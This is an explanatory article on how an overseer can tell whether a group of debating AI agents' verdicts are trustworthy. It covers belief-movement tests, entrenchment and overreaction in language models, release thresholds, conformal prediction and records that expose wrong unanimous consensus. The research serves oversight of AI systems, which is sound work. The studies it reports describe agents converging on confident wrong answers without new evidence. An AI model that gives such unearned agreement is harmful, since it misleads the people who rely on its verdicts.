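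The test becomes useful when the overseer adds up movement and lost uncertainty over many questions. If the agents averaged 0.59 of movement for every 0.01 of lost uncertainty over a hundred unrelated software changes, something would clearly be wrong. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using the standard statistical approximation only if total movement is at least 3. If the company follows each question until its answer is known, rational forecasts that start at 50% should take about 12 questions to reach that total, and those that start at 95% should take about 63.

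Excess movement suggests that agents overreact to new evidence or forget earlier evidence, while too little suggests that they underreact or favour what they already believe. In a market, excess movement can also come from the trading rules. In the earlier example of two traders and a market maker with low liquidity, the first four trades produce about 0.25 of movement and reduce uncertainty by only 0.02, though neither trader changes its beliefs.

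### Too much movement early, too little late

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. Prices for sporting events on Betfair, a large betting exchange, moved by about the right amount once the researchers removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

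An average can be correct even when the judgments behind it contain opposite errors. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, gave 500 people evidence of 16 different strengths about a question with two equally likely answers. People overreacted when the evidence justified a probability below 60% and underreacted when it justified more than about 67%. On the researchers' fitted curve, evidence that should move someone from 50% to 51% moved people to about 52% on average, and evidence that should move them to 90% moved them to about 83%.

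The same pattern appeared in markets. The researchers couldn't observe the strength of each piece of news, so they used the time left before the outcome as a stand-in, since news is usually more informative about tomorrow than about three months from now. They studied over 20,000 sporting events and more than 4 million daily prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of American shares. Prices generally moved too much when the outcome was far away and too little when it was close, though hockey was a partial exception. For the options, the switch happened roughly two weeks before they expired.

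If a market of AI agents behaves in the same way, an overseer should give less weight to an early swing and more to a late one. Applying the test to financial prices requires further assumptions, because those prices also reflect attitudes to risk. People pay extra for a contract that pays out when they expect to be poor, so its price isn't just the probability they assign to the payout. Augenblick and Lazarus (2022), in *Restrictions on Asset-Price Movements Under Rational Expectations*, calculated how much risk aversion would explain the excess movement in option prices. The amount was often implausibly high, and in many cases no amount was enough under the stricter version of their test.

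### Do language models entrench or overreact?

He and colleagues applied their test, which fits a line to changes in belief, to six models reasoning without new evidence. The models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, considered forecasting questions, contested opinions and decisions about academic papers. With step-by-step reasoning, the line's slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and prompt, so beliefs tended to move further towards the side they had started on.

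The average slope was 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for contested opinions. With a slope of 0.103, two opinions that start 50 points apart move about 5 points further apart in one step of reasoning. On forecasting questions, combinations with slopes further from zero also tended to have less accurate forecasts.

Debates on forecasting questions, by contrast, showed no significant entrenchment. When two copies of a model argued opposite sides, none of the 18 slopes differed significantly from zero, and twelve were slightly negative. Debates about academic papers did show entrenchment, with significant positive slopes in 11 of 18 combinations. An overseer therefore can't assume that debate either removes or causes entrenchment.

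More recent models seem to make the opposite mistake and overreact to new data. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke and colleagues had five frontier models choose experiments in batches, seeing each batch's results before choosing the next. The models' beliefs moved too much on every dataset the researchers could analyse, and most of all after the first results. High beliefs tended to fall relative to low ones. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) also reports overreaction. When Qwen3-32B raised its forecast of the next value in a series, the new forecast tended to be too high, especially for series in which changes quickly faded.

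The two findings are compatible. A group of agents could become more committed to its first opinion through discussion without new evidence, then change its judgment too much when a test result comes in. Nobody has shown both effects in the same group of agents, but a company could look for them by separating rounds with new evidence from rounds of discussion alone.

Measurement noise complicates both tests. Suppose the overseer estimates a fixed belief by taking a fresh poll of 50 votes each time, and each vote has a 62% chance of being "safe". Sampling error alone produces 0.0094 of movement between consecutive polls. After 25 changes, this adds up to 0.236, as much as a rational forecast starting at 62% should move in total, even though the model hasn't changed.

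Measurement error also distorts the slope. An unusually high first measurement is often partly due to error, so the next one tends to be lower. If true beliefs vary between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 10, a rational agent will show a slope of −0.2. Akke and colleagues corrected for this and still found overreaction. The paper by He and colleagues made no such correction, but independent errors would have pushed its slopes down, so the entrenchment it found may be stronger than it looks.

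### Errors that leave the reading still

Some groups pass the movement test and are still unreliable, because the test can't detect a bias in steps that start from exactly 50%. If agents always begin there and always move to 75% after talking, movement and the fall in uncertainty are both 0.0625, so the group passes. But the change was predictable, and the agents should have started at 75%. To catch this, the overseer would also have to check the average change, which is 25 points here but should be zero.

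An information cascade passes the test because the outsider's estimate is rational. In the earlier example, that estimate stopped moving after two posts of "safe". The test uses only the public estimate, so later agents' unreported test failures do not affect the result. In Choi and colleagues' model of debate, beliefs form a martingale, so a group can also pass while learning nothing about the question.

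When agents share an error, their estimates may never move, so a test based on movement can miss the error. Suppose five copies of a model give each of 100 software changes a 95% chance of being safe in every round, but only 80 of the changes are safe. Movement and the reduction in uncertainty are both zero, so the agents pass a test that checks whether the two are equal.

The company can catch this error by adding the outcome to each record as a final forecast of 100% or 0%. The 80 safe changes then add very little movement, but each of the 20 unsafe ones adds 0.9025. Average movement is 0.1825, almost four times the fall in uncertainty of 0.0475. The company can calculate this only after the thirty days in which it might have to withdraw each change. The result can help it interpret the agents' next steady 95%, but it comes too late for the changes already released.

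## Acting on a judgment that has not settled

The company learns whether the software change was safe only after releasing it, so the overseer has to act on an earlier reading. The overseer can release the change, hold it back, wait for a later reading, or pass the case to a human reviewer.

### When a probability is high enough

Suppose a safe release gains the company 1 unit, an unsafe one costs it 10, and holding the change back is worth nothing. If the change is safe with probability *p*, releasing it has an expected value of

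$$p\times 1-(1-p)\times 10 = 11p-10,$$

which is positive only if *p* is above 10/11, or about 91%. At 62%, a release would lose 3.18 units on average.

Now suppose a reviewer costs 0.3 units and is always right. Sending the case to the reviewer is worth *p* − 0.3, which beats holding the change back if *p* is above 30% and beats releasing it if *p* is below 97%. At 62%, the overseer should call the reviewer. Real reviewers make mistakes, though, and seeing the agents' verdict can make them more error-prone. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which doctors' diagnostic accuracy fell by 14 percentage points when they saw a language model's wrong suggestions.

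### When waiting pays

If the reading is a rational forecast, its expected later value equals its present value, so waiting will not raise it on average. Waiting can still be worthwhile if the news is strong enough to change the decision, because the overseer can release the change after good news and hold it back after bad news.

Without the reviewer, the software trial moves the forecast from 62% to either 80% or 20%. Both are below the required 91%, so the overseer would hold the change back either way, and a single trial has no value for this decision. After one pass, a second independent pass would raise the odds from 4:1 to 9.8:1, just short of the required 10:1. A third would raise them to 24:1, or 96%.

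There is a 45.7% chance that the change is safe and passes all three trials, and a 1.9% chance that it is unsafe and passes all three. Releasing it only after three passes is therefore worth 0.457 − 10 × 0.019, or about 0.27 units. The company should run the trials if the total loss from running them and delaying the release is less than that, although an overseer who valued each trial separately would not have run any.

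Waiting can also be better when the reading is already above 91%. At 95%, releasing immediately is worth 0.45 units. Running one trial first and releasing only if it passes is worth 0.67, because a failure would lower the forecast to 74% and stop the release.

The overseer could also release the change as soon as the reading first reaches 91%. This rule is sound for a rational forecast, because such a forecast is calibrated whenever the overseer stops. A rational forecast that starts at 62% reaches 91% at most 68% of the time. With a noisy reading, the same rule tends to pick moments when noise has pushed the reading up.

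The value of another round of debate is harder to predict. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested groups of ten copies of small models. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as letting each agent reconsider alone, and was no more accurate. *From Debate to Decision* used three different, more capable models, and debate helped. On engineering questions, the accuracy of their majority vote rose from 67.6% to 77.9% after one exchange and to 80.0% after three. But one of the three, DeepSeek-R1, improved from 58.4% to 78.3% by reconsidering alone, so much of the benefit of waiting may come from extra thinking rather than the exchange.

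### The same reading after different rounds

The 91% threshold applies to the probability that the change is safe, which may differ from the reading on the screen. The company needs past cases to convert the reading into that probability, with a separate conversion for each round. Suppose 50 past changes had a reading near 80% after round one, and 45 were safe. Another 50 had a reading near 80% after round four, and 33 were safe. A reading of 80% then implies a 90% probability of safety after round one and 66% after round four. Pooling all 100 cases gives 78%, which would make the reading look well calibrated even though it is off by about 10 points after round one and 14 after round four.

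Real differences between rounds can be larger. The system that Wang and colleagues studied asks the small model Qwen3-8B a medical question eight times. If the answers differ, it retrieves documents and asks another eight times, stopping when all eight answers agree or after eight rounds. Every case that reaches agreement therefore ends with a tally of 100%. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, answers that were unanimous in the first round were wrong 13.4% of the time, compared with 58.2% for those that became unanimous in round four. Harder questions probably take longer to settle, and the prompt for later rounds also told the model to converge. An overseer can use the round to estimate the error rate without knowing why the rates differ, as long as the cause stays the same.

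A conversion may not hold for other kinds of questions. Unanimous first-round answers were wrong 22.3% of the time on another medical benchmark and 79.0% of the time on a set of expert-level questions.

Higher stated confidence does not always mean that a judgment is more likely to be right. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) had three GPT-5.5 Chat agents judge whether a text supported a claim. Agents that stated a confidence between 60% and 70% were right 62.9% of the time, while those that stated 90% or more were right only about 58% of the time. *Refine and Align* (2025) tested agents on questions about images and found that the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 14.6 to 18.8 percentage points with more rounds of debate.

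The conversion takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that more than 10 in 11 changes with a given reading are safe, the company needs at least 32 past cases if none failed, or 51 if one failed. It needs that many for each round at which it might act. It also learns outcomes only for changes it released, so it will have no outcomes for changes with low readings unless it tries some of them on a few machines.

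### Conformal prediction on a small set of past cases

*From Debate to Decision* uses past cases to decide when a program may act alone. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B answered multiple-choice questions over four rounds. They answered independently in the first round, and read a summary of the previous round before each later one. Each agent gave a probability for every option, and the program averaged the three agents' probabilities with equal weights. It then used conformal prediction to select a list of answers.

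For a small example, take nine past questions and aim for lists that include the correct answer 80% of the time.

1. Look up the average probability that the agents gave to each correct answer. Suppose these are 97%, 95%, 92%, 90%, 85%, 78%, 70%, 45% and 10%.
2. Subtract each from 1 to get a score. The scores run from 0.03 to 0.90, and a high score means that the agents gave the correct answer little probability.
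3. With *n* past cases and a permitted miss rate of α, take the score at rank ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the smallest. Here the rank is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.55.
4. For a new question, list every answer whose score would be 0.55 or less, which means every answer with an average probability of at least 45%.

If the agents give answer A 88%, the list contains only A and the program acts on it. If they give A 48% and B 46%, the list contains both, and the case goes to a human. If no answer reaches 45%, the list is empty and a human reviews the whole question.

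If the new question comes from the same source as the past ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest, in which case the correct answer is on the list. The agents' probabilities don't have to be calibrated for this to work. With fewer than 19 past cases, the list must include every possible answer to meet a 95% target.

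The guarantee applies to all lists together, so lists with a single answer can be wrong more often. Suppose the target is 95% and 40% of questions produce a single-answer list. All the permitted errors could fall on those questions, which would make 12.5% of the single answers wrong, while the company can tolerate only about 9%. For a yes-or-no question like the software change, a list containing both "safe" and "unsafe" also does not narrow the reviewer's options.

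### Wrong consensus, and how much of it the lists caught

The main test had 4,158 questions from eight subjects in MMLU-Pro. The agents initially disagreed on 1,963 of them, and 469 of these disputes (23.9%) ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer. The rate ranged from 12.1% in mathematics to 34.8% in law. Across all 4,158 questions, 586 debates ended in a wrong consensus and 3,434 in a correct one.

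With a 95% target, the final list had more than one answer in 81.9% of the wrong-consensus cases, so the program would have sent those cases to a human. It would also have sent 31.9% of the correct-consensus cases, or more than two correct verdicts for every error it caught. About 4% of the remaining unanimous verdicts were wrong, down from 14.6%.

The results behind these averages vary widely by subject. In law, the lists flagged 97.5% of wrong verdicts but also 95.9% of right ones, so they barely distinguished the two. In mathematics, they flagged only 11.4% of wrong verdicts, because the agents were nearly certain even when wrong.

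The researchers also let the program stop at the first round that left only one answer on the list. Accuracy on cases resolved before the final round ranged from 90.0% to 96.8% across subjects. In law it was 90.0%, compared with 67.9% for a rule that stopped at unanimity. The paper attributes this to selection, since the program resolves the easier cases and passes on the rest. Only 6.2% of law questions reached a single-answer list, and the 90.0% figure comes from about 30 questions. In mathematics, where almost every question reached one, the lists gave no advantage. The coverage guarantee does not apply to this stopping rule, and the paper leaves an anytime-valid version to later work.

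A much simpler rule, acting only when the leading answer had an average probability of at least 95%, worked about as well. It flagged 79.4% of wrong verdicts and 26.8% of right ones. Conformal prediction adds the guarantee and a list of the answers that remain plausible.

More debate also made a stricter guarantee less useful. With a 99% target, the average list in psychology grew from 6.0 of the ten options after the agents answered independently to 8.7 after the last round. The agents had become more confident even when they were wrong, so they gave almost no probability to the correct answer on some past questions. To include such answers, the program had to list nearly every option. A company worried about rare failures might learn more from an early list than from the final one, although even six answers are too many to be much help.

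### Other records an overseer can keep

| Record | Extra cost | What it can reveal | Evidence that it helps find wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First independent answers | None, if the agents answer alone first | Doubts that later agreement hides | Tested |
| Response to contrary evidence | A search and a new set of answers | Agreement with weak support | Tested on small models |
| Parallel runs | One full process per run | Verdicts that depend on chance | Tested, mostly on older models |
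| Order of contributions | None to record, one run per extra order to test | Verdicts that depend on who spoke first | Influence tested, use as a warning inferred |
| New facts in each round | A log, and someone to check it | Opinions that move without evidence | Mainly inferred from theory |

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026), seven models judged whether programs were correct, first alone and then in three rounds of debate. On the 291 programs for which every judge gave a usable answer in every round, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round of debate, while the majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. Before the debate, 16 of the 24 wrong majority verdicts had at least one dissenter. By the end, all 22 wrong verdicts were unanimous.

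Dissent was a weaker warning than this suggests, because judges also dissented from many correct verdicts. Split votes were wrong 9% of the time, compared with 7% for unanimous votes. Reviewing every split vote would have meant checking 176 programs to find 16 errors. A close vote was a better warning. Across all 600 programs in the study, the majority was right 65.3% of the time when the vote was 4 to 3 and 85.5% of the time otherwise.

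The overseer should save the agents' answers before they reconsider them. When Shu asked the judges to reconsider without seeing one another's verdicts, this alone produced about 80% of the rise in unanimity.

Wang and colleagues compared how well the first answers and the full record of each case distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones. They measured how often a signal ranks a randomly chosen right verdict above a wrong one, where 50% is chance. On MedQA, agreement in the last round scored 51.2% and agreement in the first round scored 67.7%. A score built from 34 features of the whole process reached 69.6%, so the first answers already contained most of the useful information.

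When the first answers all agree, they can't be used to tell right verdicts from wrong ones. In these cases, Wang and colleagues had the model search for documents that supported other answers, then answer eight more times with those documents. The majority changed for 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong verdicts, depending on the benchmark, and for 3.3% to 5.5% of right ones. Telling the model to act as devil's advocate without giving it documents changed none of the 746 verdicts tested.

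Most wrong verdicts still survived the challenge, which typically took 114 seconds, compared with 72 for the original answers. When the program combined the challenge with a check on whether the eight explanations supported one another, it could answer 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions with an error rate of 9.0% instead of 13.4%.

Parallel runs help with single agents. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) found that acting only when three runs agreed gave 87% to 88% accuracy, 6 to 14 points better than one run, but the agents could then answer only 54% to 62% of the questions.

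In *Every Response Counts*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran whole multi-agent conversations several times and measured how much the transcripts varied. In two-agent conversations, this measure ranked right verdicts above wrong ones 56% to 74% of the time, compared with 52% to 57% for a method that compared only the final answers. A debate like the one in *From Debate to Decision* takes 12 model calls, so five runs take 60. Like the separate worlds in the song experiment, repeated runs show how much chance affected the result, but they can't reveal a mistake that occurs in every run.

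Speaking order affects both influence and accuracy. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) had one stronger model debate two copies of a weaker one, with the agents speaking in turn for four rounds. When the two sides started with different answers and one of those answers won, the stronger model's answer won 79.8% of the time if that model spoke first and 58.8% if it spoke last. Overall accuracy was 68.8% when the stronger model spoke first and 66.4% when it spoke last.

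In the earlier cascade example, letting the best-informed agent go first made the group less accurate. But that agent's test was only 1 percentage point better than the others', while the stronger models here averaged 62.3% alone, 21 points above the weaker ones' 41.3%.

Ji tried all six speaking orders for a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst orders ranged from 1.6 to 8.0 points across six benchmarks, and the first speaker tended to pull the panel towards the verdict its role favoured. The company could rerun a debate in another order and send the case to a human if the verdict changes. This is a reasonable inference from the two experiments, but neither tested whether verdicts that change with speaking order are more often wrong.

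The last record in the table is a log of new facts. *TRACE* (2026) proposes measuring how much of the change in agents' beliefs coincides with newly admitted evidence. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) gives the theoretical argument for this measurement. If each round's answers depend only on the previous round's, debate can redistribute beliefs but cannot add information about the evidence. Many debates don't fully meet this condition, because the agents can reread the question and notice something they missed.

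Ji found that second-round arguments usually added little to what the agents had already said. Arguments with more new content also came with correct verdicts somewhat less often, perhaps because agents look for more to say when a case is difficult. An overseer should therefore log test results and newly opened files separately from new arguments, and shouldn't treat an argument's novelty as a good sign in itself.

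The log should also keep each fact from its first mention, since later messages may drop it. Wan and colleagues found that agents lost even more facts when messages passed along a chain instead of reaching everyone. In a chain, GPT-4.1 agents kept only 27% of the critical facts on news issues.
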